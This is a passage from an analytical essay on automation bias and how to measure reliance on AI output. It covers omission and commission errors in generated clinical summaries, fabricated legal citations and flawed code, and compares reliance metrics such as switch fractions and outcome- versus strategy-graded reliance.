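People believe most of what they know because someone told them. A patient who takes a pharmacist's advice has not normally failed to look for evidence, and nobody would call this a bias. The manager with the deleted contract is in a similar position, except that the source is a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people at tasks they cannot verify at all or within a reasonable time.

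Relying on testimony can still be a mistake. If the manager knows that the model often misreads scanned contracts, relying on its answer may be overreliance even when no copy of the contract survives. The mistake is choosing or trusting the source, whereas automation bias is using the source in place of available information about the question itself.

The loan officer case complicates this boundary because the officer knew something about the system, not the applicant. If any evidence of a system's weaknesses counted as contrary evidence, a general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would put such evidence within everyone's reach, and the condition would exclude almost nobody. The evidence has to be more specific, like the officer's knowledge of a weakness that affected this kind of applicant. A general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it gives no reason to reject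 one answer over another.

Some people also follow a system against the evidence without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their professional risk. This behaviour could look exactly like strong automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues exclude it because it comes from institutional incentives. Nobody can therefore diagnose the strong form from a decision alone.

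### Unreasonable workload

Jovchevski and colleagues exclude overworked operators for the same reason. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli military system that produced lists of potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved many targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after only a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if we can't reasonably suppose the analysts had time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. That explanation directs attention to whoever decided how quickly the analysts had to work.

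The exclusion is difficult to apply consistently. Jovchevski and colleagues also present the US Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, as an example of the harm automation bias can do. Cummings reports that its operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked training. By the standard applied to Lavender, they may not have had a fair chance either. The cases may differ because the Patriot operators had already seen incorrect displays, which gave them grounds for doubt before the ten seconds began, but they may still not have had time to act on that doubt.

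Researchers also expect a higher workload to increase automation bias, so the exclusion cannot cover every busy person. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The number of correct judgments overturned by wrong AI estimates was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was 27.79 percentage points with it and 19.42 without it. Time pressure can make a bias worse even when people can still check, so it would be odd to call these errors automation bias in one condition and something else in the other.

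For generative AI, it matters who created the workload. An employee who must approve 400 generated summaries in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the employer has made proper checking impossible. A person who chooses to generate 400 summaries and has no deadline cannot blame the volume for a failure to check them.

### The judgment hidden in "accessible"

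An opponent of the condition can object that it is a moral judgment disguised as a fact. Jovchevski and colleagues say that evidence is not accessible if consulting it would be unreasonably costly. Two observers might agree that checking the amended contract takes an hour and requires a lawyer, and that a mistake would cost £5,000, but still disagree about whether the manager should have checked, and therefore about whether automation bias occurred. It would also be circular to argue that the manager should have checked because failing to do so was automation bias, since calling it automation bias already assumes that the manager should have checked.

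The best reply is that negligence works the same way, and people use that concept without much trouble. Whether a driver was negligent depends on how much care the road required, and some drivers are clearly negligent while others clearly are not. Jovchevski and colleagues already treat weak automation bias as a kind of negligence, so a standard of reasonable effort is not a problem for their account. Professions can set the standard in advance, for instance by requiring a pharmacist to compare every generated dose with the patient's chart. How much checking is worthwhile is a separate question, which a cost-benefit model can address.

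This reply works for roles with known duties, such as a pilot's. It is less convincing for much language model use. A tenant who asks a model about the notice period in a lease, for example, has no role-appropriate expertise and no professional standard to meet. A tenant who ignores the lease on the screen still clearly shows automation bias, and someone who relies on an answer that nobody can check clearly does not. For cases in between, a researcher can report how long the check would have taken, what skill it required and whether the person attempted it. Those facts are more informative than the label, and observers can agree on them even if they disagree about how much effort was reasonable.

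## Omission and commission errors in generated text and code

The manager got one answer about the supplier contract, and it was wrong. The accuracy of most generated documents is more mixed. Suppose a hospital doctor asks a language model to summarise a patient's record of several hundred pages and gets back twenty statements.

Eighteen of the summary's statements are accurate. One is false because it gives the patient's daily dose of ramipril, taken for high blood pressure, as 10 mg instead of 2.5 mg. Another, "Known anxiety, with four emergency visits this year", is true but misleading, because three of the visits were for asthma attacks. The summary also omits the penicillin allergy listed in the patient's record. The doctor reads the summary, finds nothing odd in it and signs it.

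### What the doctor got wrong

Accepting the false dose is a commission error because the doctor has acted on wrong output. Signing counts as an act because it puts the wrong dose into the record, even before anyone prescribes anything. If the doctor signed without opening the medication list, the error is also a clear case of automation bias. A doctor who opened the list but misread it would have made the same commission error without skipping the check.

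Missing the allergy resembles an omission error, since the summary gave no sign of it. But Skitka's students had an aid that was supposed to announce every event, so when it announced nothing, they could assume that nothing had happened. A summary leaves out most of the record by design, so the absence of a minor condition such as a bunion means very little. Doctors do expect any summary used for prescribing to include drug allergies. Whether the doctor made an omission error therefore depends on a convention about what such a summary should contain.

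If the summary had said "no known allergies", this would have been a commission error instead of an omission, because the doctor would have accepted a false statement. The danger to the patient would have been the same. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, which tested an AI system for recording medication histories, reports 36 commission errors, including a prawn allergy recorded as "nil known", and ten omissions.

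Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, met the same difficulty on a larger scale. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that turn a consultation into a draft clinical note. The largest group of errors, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication lists. This group is labelled "omissions", but 20 of its findings came from a search for fabrications. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

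The word "omission" also has two meanings here. In audits of clinical notes, it means a fact missing from the text, while in automation research it means a person's failure to act. If the doctor later prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, that is an action. But it still resembles an omission error, because the summary didn't recommend amoxicillin and the doctor failed to respond to an allergy that the summary left out.

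The statement about anxiety puts two facts side by side so that one seems to explain the other. This fault fits neither category well. A doctor who looked up each half would find both correct, so there is no wrong output to accept. Nothing is necessarily missing either, since the asthma attacks could appear in full twelve statements later.

Real notes contain similar faults. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the clinician said that sudden weight gain was a reason to seek urgent contact, but the note attached it to the instructions for booking a routine appointment. Fox and colleagues classified this as wrong output. Two of the three scribes also produced physical examination findings for telephone consultations, which Fox and colleagues classified as an addition. The patient may have described a rash accurately, but a later reader would think that a clinician had seen it.

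Human coders make equally debatable choices. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed doctors' comments on AI summaries of patient records. One doctor complained that a summary left out a severe premenstrual disorder for which the patient's medication had changed, and wondered whether the model was biased against mentioning women's symptoms. The researchers give this comment as their only example of bias, although the error in the summary was an omission.

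### Four ways to count the same errors

How badly the doctor did depends on what one counts. Suppose the doctor makes four decisions after signing: to renew the ramipril at 10 mg, to prescribe amoxicillin, to book an anxiety review instead of an asthma review, and to order a routine blood test.

| Unit | What is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Signed summaries with at least one error | 1 of 1 |
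| Statement | False statements accepted | 1 of 20 |
| Decision | Later decisions that the errors made worse | 3 of 4 |
| Error | Errors caught before signing | 0 of 3 |

If the doctor had corrected the dose, the document count would have stayed the same, the statement count would have fallen to zero, and the doctor would have caught one of the three errors. If the patient had come in with a sprained wrist and needed no drugs, perhaps none of the day's decisions would have gone wrong, but the errors would still have been there for the next doctor.

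The statement count leaves out the missing allergy because it is not one of the twenty statements. An omission rate needs a different denominator, such as the number of facts in the record that belong in a summary. Asgari and colleagues used a separate denominator for omissions in a study that Fox and colleagues cite. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in generated notes, and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts. The two percentages are not directly comparable because their denominators differ.

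Fox and colleagues' own results change just as much depending on what is counted. Of their 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one error that remained after checking. There were 618 such findings, but some described the same mistake, and grouping those that a single correction would fix left about 265 distinct errors. The median note had no findings, and the most in any one note was 18.

How common omissions seem also depends on what a study counts. Omissions made up 23.1% of these findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. But Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the one earlier study that counted the same way. Differences in what studies count may therefore explain much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI scribes mainly leave things out.

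The standard for what counts as an error matters at least as much. Fox and colleagues instructed two AI models to refute each suspected error if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. When they re-reviewed a fifth of the notes using one of these models and a more lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes failed.

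Clinician review did not resolve this, because a physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings but also upheld all nine in a set that the models had rejected. Either the strict standard discards many real errors or, as Fox and colleagues concede, clinicians checking flagged errors tend to agree with the flag.

Omissions are especially open to dispute because someone has to judge whether the missing fact mattered. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently reviewed 250 candidate omissions from 25 generated hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them (56.4%) clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71 (28.4%). An auditor could report either total, depending on whether both clinicians had to agree.

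### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting errors themselves, as Skitka did with the gauges. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors received AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit them before sending. Four of the drafts contained a planted error. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

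Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* also reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. The failure rate is 95% when counted by doctor and about 67% when counted by planted error. If every doctor answered all 18 messages, they sent 360 replies, of which about 53, or 15%, contained a planted error. All three rates describe the same behaviour, but the last would have been lower if the experimenters had added more correct drafts.

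Biro and colleagues planted both kinds of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in that study caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This is some evidence against the common view, which Kahl and colleagues share, that missing information is harder for people to detect. But four planted errors are too few to settle the matter, and a patient's message is much shorter than a hospital record. A doctor can remember the whole message while reading the reply, and may therefore notice an unanswered question.

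Kahl and colleagues' own figures come from ten doctors' comments on 147 summaries. Of these comments, 46 were about missing information and only five were about invented or wrong information. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and some records were too long for it to process, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. They also include only the problems doctors noticed, so they don't measure the share of errors that doctors caught.

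NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six fictitious diagnostic cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group assigned flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

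The preprint's title, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, attributes the result to automation bias, but the other group received correct suggestions, which could have raised its scores. A physician who recognized and ignored every flawed suggestion would still have lacked that help. The gap therefore combines the harm of following bad advice with the loss of good advice, and separating them would require a third group without ChatGPT. A single reasoning score also does not distinguish a physician who adopted a wrong diagnosis from one who never considered a diagnosis that the model left out.

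*CARE* (2026) tested whether flagging possible errors helps. Three clinicians compared generated summaries with their source documents, sometimes with possible omissions and inventions flagged on the screen. They highlighted missing sentences they considered important and edited the summaries. With the flags, the clinicians' own detection of omissions rose by 9.9 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant.

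A second measure in the same experiment, "assisted coverage", rose for all three clinicians, but it counts an omission as identified if the tool flagged it, even if the clinician did not highlight it. The clinicians' own highlighting is a better measure of how people use AI output. Even that may overstate how many omissions a busy doctor signing a summary would notice, because the clinicians, unlike that doctor, had instructions to look for missing material.

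AI reviewers have trouble noticing missing facts. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. They asked AI models to score the notes against the transcript, then checked whether the flawed note received the lower score. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Across eight ways of asking, the models succeeded on 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of those with a missing fact. The main tests used a GPT model with its reasoning switched off. A Gemini model with minimal reasoning did somewhat better but showed the same gap.

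Fox and colleagues suggest that a missing fact gives the model no text to examine. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one. This is still far from reliable, but it suggests that doctors could also start with a list of things to look for. If the list includes allergies, a doctor has a chance of finding both the wrong dose and the omitted allergy, while looking up each statement in the summary would catch only the dose.

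### Invented legal citations

The clearest commission errors occur in law, when a language model generates a fictitious court decision and a lawyer cites it in a brief without looking it up. The lawyer acts on false output by filing the brief, and searching for the citation in a legal database would usually have exposed the problem.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of such cases. It covers decisions where a court found or implied that someone relied on invented AI content, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to a blog post by the company Vaquill. The total tripled in less than ten months. More people may be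 filing invented citations, but courts may also be looking harder for them.

Each court decision counts as one entry, however many fabricated authorities the case involved. One North Carolina case from April 2026 involved nine. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and checked properly, so the total cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Many entries also concern people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation.

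Charlotin distinguishes fabricated authorities, false quotations, and real authorities that a filing misrepresents. A Maine case from May 2026 had one of each. All three are commission errors, but they need different checks. Confirming that a case exists catches a fabricated authority, while catching a misrepresented one requires reading the decision and understanding what the court held.

A brief that omits a precedent fatal to its argument would hardly ever enter the database, because it contains no fake citation for a judge to find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules under which filers must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". That wording guards well against commission errors, but it covers only the authorities the filing cites.

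### A security hole and a missing safeguard

The same distinction exists in code. Suppose the hospital asks a language model for a web page where patients can look up their appointments, and the code has two security flaws.

The program inserts whatever a patient types in the surname box directly into a database command. Someone who types a fragment of database code instead of a surname can change the command and retrieve everyone's appointments, which is called SQL injection. A reviewer can point to the line that causes the vulnerability, so approving the program is a commission error.

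The other flaw is that the program never checks whether an appointment belongs to the patient who is logged in. Each appointment has a number in its web address, so anyone who changes 1041 to 1042 can read a stranger's appointment. Every line does what it appears to do, and a test in which patients open their own appointments would pass. Approving code with this flaw resembles missing the allergy, because the reviewer has to think of the safeguard to notice its absence.

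The distinction between omission and commission errors is not always clear. One could also describe SQL injection as an omission, because the code lacks a step that keeps typed text separate from commands. The distinction also depends on what the reviewer sees. If the hospital's old program had the ownership check and the model removed it while rewriting the page, a reviewer looking at a list of changes would see a deleted line, but one who opened only the finished program would see nothing wrong.

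### Whether two categories are enough

The main reason to keep the two categories is that they call for different searches, with the doctor starting from the summary to find commission errors and from the record or a list of essential items to find omissions. An "Allergies" heading that the doctor must fill in before signing partly makes up for the missing alarm, because the doctor can see a blank space, but it would not help the doctor catch the wrong ramipril dose.

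The anxiety statement would fit a third category, for true statements that mislead. Some researchers already use more than two categories. The protocol for a study of patient discharge documents, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, has seven, including contradictions and linguistic faults such as unsafe oversimplification. But a category for misleading true statements would be hard to apply, because whether a true sentence misleads depends on who reads it and why. A doctor who already knows about the patient's asthma may read the anxiety statement correctly.

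The third category is worth having if researchers test it on readers instead of relying on a reviewer's judgment. They could ask doctors who had read only the summary why the patient came to the emergency department, and compare their answers with those of doctors who had read the record. If many in the first group answered "anxiety", the statement misled them. Without such a test, reviewers would probably use the category for any wording they disliked.

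Another option is to drop the categories and report the share of errors caught. This works well in planted-error experiments and treats the false dose, the misleading statement and the missing allergy alike, but it ignores how serious each error is. A doctor who corrected the dose and the misleading statement but missed the allergy would score two out of three, the same as one who caught the dose and the allergy but missed the misleading statement, even though the second doctor did much more for the patient.

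Planting errors does not guarantee agreement about their importance either. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers inserted errors into radiology reports and intended all of them to be clinically significant, but the radiologists who reviewed the reports graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. In real documents, the number of errors to find is even less certain. One doctor in Kahl and colleagues' study objected that a summary included the patient's bunions and childhood chickenpox, but another reviewer might have counted leaving them out as an omission.

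Studies that report a catch rate also need to count false alarms, because a doctor who rewrote all twenty statements from the record would catch every false one but waste most of the effort. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which tested how well older AI models corrected lists of answers, found that the largest model recovered 37.5% of the missing entries, compared with 10% for the smallest. But the largest model also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each list that was already complete.

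For these reasons, the two categories are best used only to describe errors, with a separate catch rate for each and serious errors reported separately. Even then, a low catch rate does not establish automation bias. A doctor reading several hundred pages without the summary might also have missed the penicillin allergy, in which case the summary failed to help but did not cause the mistake.

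## What counts as the correct decision when judging reliance

To find out whether the summary caused the doctor's mistake, we would need to know what the doctor would have decided without it. Many experiments on AI advice approach this by asking people for one answer before they see the advice and a final answer afterward. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the person as the judge. Of 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this sequence.

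### Scoring the answers

Suppose a manager answers 100 yes-or-no questions about supplier contracts, such as whether a contract allows price increases. The manager answers each question alone, sees an AI system's answer, and then answers again. The manager's first answer is right 70 times, and the AI's answer is right 90 times. When the two answers agree, the manager keeps the first one.

| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
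|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Here it is 87%, but mostly because the manager and the AI agreed on 66 questions from the start. The switch fraction covers only the 34 questions on which they initially disagreed. The manager switched to the AI's answer on 21 of them, or 62%.

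The two measures can differ widely. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with help from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. Their final answers matched the AI's 67% of the time, but when their initial answers differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer only 45% of the time.

For numerical answers, researchers measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, divided by the distance between that answer and the advice. If the manager estimates a cost at £40,000, the AI estimates £60,000 and the manager settles on £55,000, the weight of advice is 0.75.

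None of these measures shows whether the manager was right to follow the AI. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong at first switches to the AI's answer when it is correct. For the manager this is 18 out of 27, or 67%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right at first keeps that answer when the AI's is wrong, which for the manager is 4 out of 7, or 57%. Both ratios leave out the questions on which the manager and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgment the manager relied on in those cases.

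*Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, describes correct AI reliance without that exclusion, as the percentage of correct AI outputs that a user agrees with. By this measure, the manager would score 81 out of 90, or 90%, although the manager had reached 63 of those 81 answers before the AI gave any advice.

Researchers disagree even on what to call the same behaviour. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares three schemes. The traditional scheme ignores the manager's first answer. When the manager replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one, this scheme labels the change "appropriate reliance", while the technology dominance scheme labels it "beneficial over-reliance". Under the traditional scheme, the table contains six overreliance errors,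 one for each wrong AI answer the manager gave as a final answer. Under Schemmer and colleagues' scheme it contains only three, because the manager had already made the other three mistakes alone. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the traditional scheme, ten that used Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and two that used technology dominance.

The technology dominance scheme includes a measure called "automation bias", which is the odds that a person gives up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by the odds that the person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice. For the manager this is 3/97 divided by 4/96, or about 0.74. A figure above 1 would mean that the AI did more harm than good in such cases. Despite its name, the measure shows how often wrong advice prevailed, not whether the manager skipped a check.

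Asking people for a first answer also changes how they behave. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, Buçinca and colleagues tested this step as a way to reduce overreliance and found that techniques of this kind reduced it more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did. People who ask a chatbot for a report have rarely written their own version beforehand, so experiments that require a first answer may show less overreliance than ordinary use would.

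### What the scores take for granted

Passi and colleagues point out that most, if not all, studies of appropriate reliance assume a ground truth, meaning that the researchers already know whether the AI's output is correct. These studies also assume that the output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Both assumptions hold for the contract questions, but often neither holds for a generated report or plan.

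Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the part of a generated text that someone relies on may be a topic, a sentence or a single word. They also write that the agreement and switch fractions presume a known truth. A researcher can calculate both fractions without knowing the right answers, but couldn't then judge whether the manager's switch fraction of 62% was too high, too low or about right.

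The first answer is also hard to obtain. In a long exchange with a chatbot, a person asks a question, objects to part of the reply and asks again. By the third reply, the first two may already have influenced the person's own view. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the judge-advisor design requires clearly separating what the person contributes from what the AI contributes, and that the few reliance studies using language models have mostly asked people whether factual statements are true or false. Those studies use generative AI but avoid most of what makes its output hard to score.

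### Outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance

In Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, whether a person relied correctly depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and propose strategy-graded reliance instead. By that standard, people rely appropriately if they accept an AI's recommendation when they could expect the AI to do better than them, and reject it otherwise.

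Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome for two reasons. First, nobody can know whether a decision to rely on something was appropriate until the result is in. A patient who chooses the best doctor in the world and then has bad luck did not choose badly. Second, identical decisions can get opposite grades. Suppose two people with identical files apply for a loan, and the AI predicts that both will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, the lender is graded right for following the AI in the first case and wrong in the second, although nothing distinguished the applicants when the lender decided.

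They also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 decisions, the AI would make about one mistake and the person about 40,000. A person who is unsure and accepts the AI's answer might do so on the one decision it gets wrong. Judged by the outcome, that is overreliance, but it would be odd to advise the person to act differently next time.

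The manager's case is closer. Suppose the manager cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong and accepts all 100, getting 90 right instead of 70. The manager has made ten overreliance errors if we judge by outcome, one for each wrong answer accepted, but none if we judge by strategy. The AI is right on 27 of the 34 questions on which they disagree, so rejecting its answer to one of them would be about four times as likely to introduce a mistake as to prevent one.

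It is fairer to grade the manager on strategy, but the company still has ten wrong answers about its contracts. If that is too many, the company needs a better system or some way of checking the answers, because telling the manager to be more sceptical would make things worse.

The strategy grade also depends on what the manager knows. Fok and Weld note that people can base their expectations on an AI's past performance alone, or also on features of the case or the recommendation itself. A camera's automatic exposure usually works well but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Similarly, if the manager knows that most of the AI's errors involve scanned contracts, accepting its answers about scans may be overreliance by strategy too. The definition doesn't specify how to grade a manager who could easily have learned about the problem but never asked.

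A good strategy grade also does not rule out automation bias. A manager who accepts every answer because reading contracts is tedious gets the same grade as one who accepts every answer after studying the AI's record.

The choice between these standards can reverse the interpretation of a result. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI's advice came without explanations, participants who were initially wrong switched to correct advice only 30% of the time, which the researchers interpreted as severe under-reliance. But the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, to ensure that participants saw plenty of wrong advice, and participants working alone were right about 55% of the time. By the strategy standard, most participants would have done best to ignore the AI unless they could tell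 its good advice from its bad. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised the switching rate to 39% but barely changed how often participants kept right answers when the AI's advice was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues also apply an overall test: reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The manager who accepts everything fails this test, because 90 right answers is no better than the AI's own score. Yet Schemmer and colleagues agree that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow whichever of the two is better on average. They set this case aside as simple, but it may be common when people use a language model on subjects they do not know.

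Fok and Weld advise preferring strategy-graded reliance, or dropping the term "appropriate reliance" and measuring overall performance. They use an example to show that a reliance score does not measure how well the work was done. Two people, Avery and Blake, sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake is 50% accurate. The AI is only 10% accurate, but both people can tell when it is right and follow it in exactly those cases. Their outcome-graded reliance is therefore nearly perfect, yet Avery ends up 82% accurate and Blake 55%.

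### Relying too much and relying on the wrong answers

A strategy can go wrong in two ways. The manager may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or may follow it about as often as is best but on the wrong questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two errors by comparing a person with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information.

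They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The manager's is 21 out of 34, or 62%. The appropriate level is the one the rational decision-maker would have, and overreliance means exceeding it.

Suppose nine of the 34 disagreements concern scanned contracts. The manager was right on seven of those and the AI on two. The AI was right on all of the other 25. The manager can see which contracts are scans, and each right answer is worth one point.

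| Quantity | How to get it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (R₀) | Always follow the better single source, here the AI | 90 |
| Benchmark (R) | Follow the AI except on scans | 95 |
| Benchmark at the manager's reliance level (Rₘ) | Follow the AI on 21 disagreements, chosen as well as possible | 91 |
| Actual performance (B) | The manager's own final answers | 85 |

The manager falls ten points short of the benchmark. Four of those points, R − Rₘ, come from following the AI less often than the appropriate level of 25 out of 34, or 74%. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other six, Rₘ − B, are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. They divide both losses by R − R₀, the most that combining the two sources could add, which is five points here. This gives 0.8 for reliance loss and 1.2 for discrimination loss.

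The same manager made six overreliance errors by the traditional count but relied on the AI too little by this one. Guo and colleagues argue that published studies contain a similar contradiction. People who do worse with AI help than the AI does alone seem to have relied on it too little, yet researchers who grade by outcome have attributed most of the loss to overreliance.

The two losses need different remedies. Telling the manager that the AI is right 90% of the time might reduce the reliance loss, but it would do little for the discrimination loss, which the manager can reduce only by learning about scans.

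Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it more than was best, but this reduced their performance very little. Their performance suffered far more because they accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

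The rational benchmark is difficult to estimate when every case is different, as is usual with text. Guo and colleagues' main method assumes that the experiment's results fully describe how each case relates to its correct answer. If no case repeats, the imaginary decision-maker in effect knows who turned out to be right, so the benchmark again judges decisions by their outcomes. Guo and colleagues report the same conclusions from a more cautious method that groups similar cases, but somebody would have to decide which generated reports count as similar.

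### When an error counts as a bias

A large loss does not prove that people reasoned badly. If a forecast makes rain likely, bringing an umbrella is not a mistake just because the day turns out dry. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can attribute a loss to bias only if participants had enough information to find the best answer in principle. Participants need to know what their options are, how they will be scored, and how the advice relates to the truth.

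Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants see an AI's prediction of whether each flight will be late, along with its confidence score, and they know that the AI is 80% accurate overall. The experimenters don't tell them how often flights are late, or whether the confidence score takes account of which prediction the AI made. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the chance of a delay from this information, so if participants follow wrong predictions, the experimenters cannot conclude that they over-relied on the AI.

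Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition, 25 did not, and four described their methods in too little detail to tell. Studies that leave out this information can still show that one display led to more accurate decisions than another, but not that people decided badly given what they knew.

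The hotel review experiment has the same weakness. Participants knew they would earn 12 cents for each correct answer, but the researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was, so participants had to judge its accuracy from only two practice reviews with feedback. The finding about the highlighted words is still valid, but the low switching rate is not evidence of a bias against AI.

If applied strictly to everyday life, this condition would rule out most claims of bias, because hardly anyone knows how often a language model is right about supplier contracts. But a manager who has the contract open does not need to know that, because the answer is in the clause. Hullman and colleagues' condition therefore supports part of Jovchevski and colleagues' position. Under both, whether a person can be called biased depends on what information they had, but Hullman and colleagues do not require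 that information to contradict the AI.

### The standards applied to a partly correct report

Suppose the manager now asks a language model for a report on a supplier. The report contains 40 factual statements, of which 38 are true. One of the false statements gives the supplier's annual revenue as £6 million instead of £4 million, and the other gives the wrong founding year. The report also omits a pending lawsuit and recommends a two-year contract. The manager corrects the year, deletes ten true statements to save space and sends the rest to the board.

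The agreement fraction depends on whether the unit is a statement or the whole report. The manager kept 29 of the 40 statements unchanged, or 73%, but the ten deletions were not disagreements. The fraction has no sensible value for the report as a whole. The switch fraction and Schemmer and colleagues' ratios require answers given before reading the report, and the manager gave none. An experimenter could ask the manager to estimate the revenue before reading the report, then see whether the manager abandoned that estimate. Asking whether the supplier faced any lawsuits would be less useful, because the question would prompt the manager to look for them.

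Grading by outcome works for the revenue figure, which is wrong and which the manager accepted, but it works badly for the whole report. If one false statement makes a report wrong, the manager should have rejected this one and lost its 38 true statements. If a report counts as right when most of it is true, the manager made no error in sending the board the false £6 million revenue figure.

Passi and colleagues present strategy grading as a response to partly correct output and suggest that it may suit generative AI better. It removes the need to know whether a particular report is right, but it requires an estimate of how accurate such reports usually are, and a sound estimate depends on someone having checked many of them. It also does not by itself deal with partial correctness. If the model usually makes two errors in such a report and the manager would make four, then under strategy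 grading the manager should accept the whole report, including the revenue figure. A better strategy would be to accept the description of the supplier's products and distrust the financial figures, but that requires separate error rates for each kind of statement.

Guo and colleagues' approach has the advantage that some errors can count more heavily than others, so a false revenue figure can matter far more than a wrong founding year. But, as they acknowledge, their framework allows only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, and the edited report is neither. Treating every statement as a separate choice would help a little, but the statements are connected. A supplier with a third less revenue, for example, may be a poor candidate for a two-year contract, and there is no known right answer against which to score that recommendation.

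The two most serious faults can be judged differently under Hullman and colleagues' condition. If the supplier's accounts were in a folder on the manager's computer, the manager had enough information to correct the revenue figure. Missing the lawsuit was not a bias unless the manager had some way of finding out about it.

Besides believing the model or writing the report alone, the manager could have opened the accounts in that folder, corrected one number and kept the rest. Opening the accounts would have taken a few minutes.

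## The cost of checking, and when accepting unchecked output is reasonable

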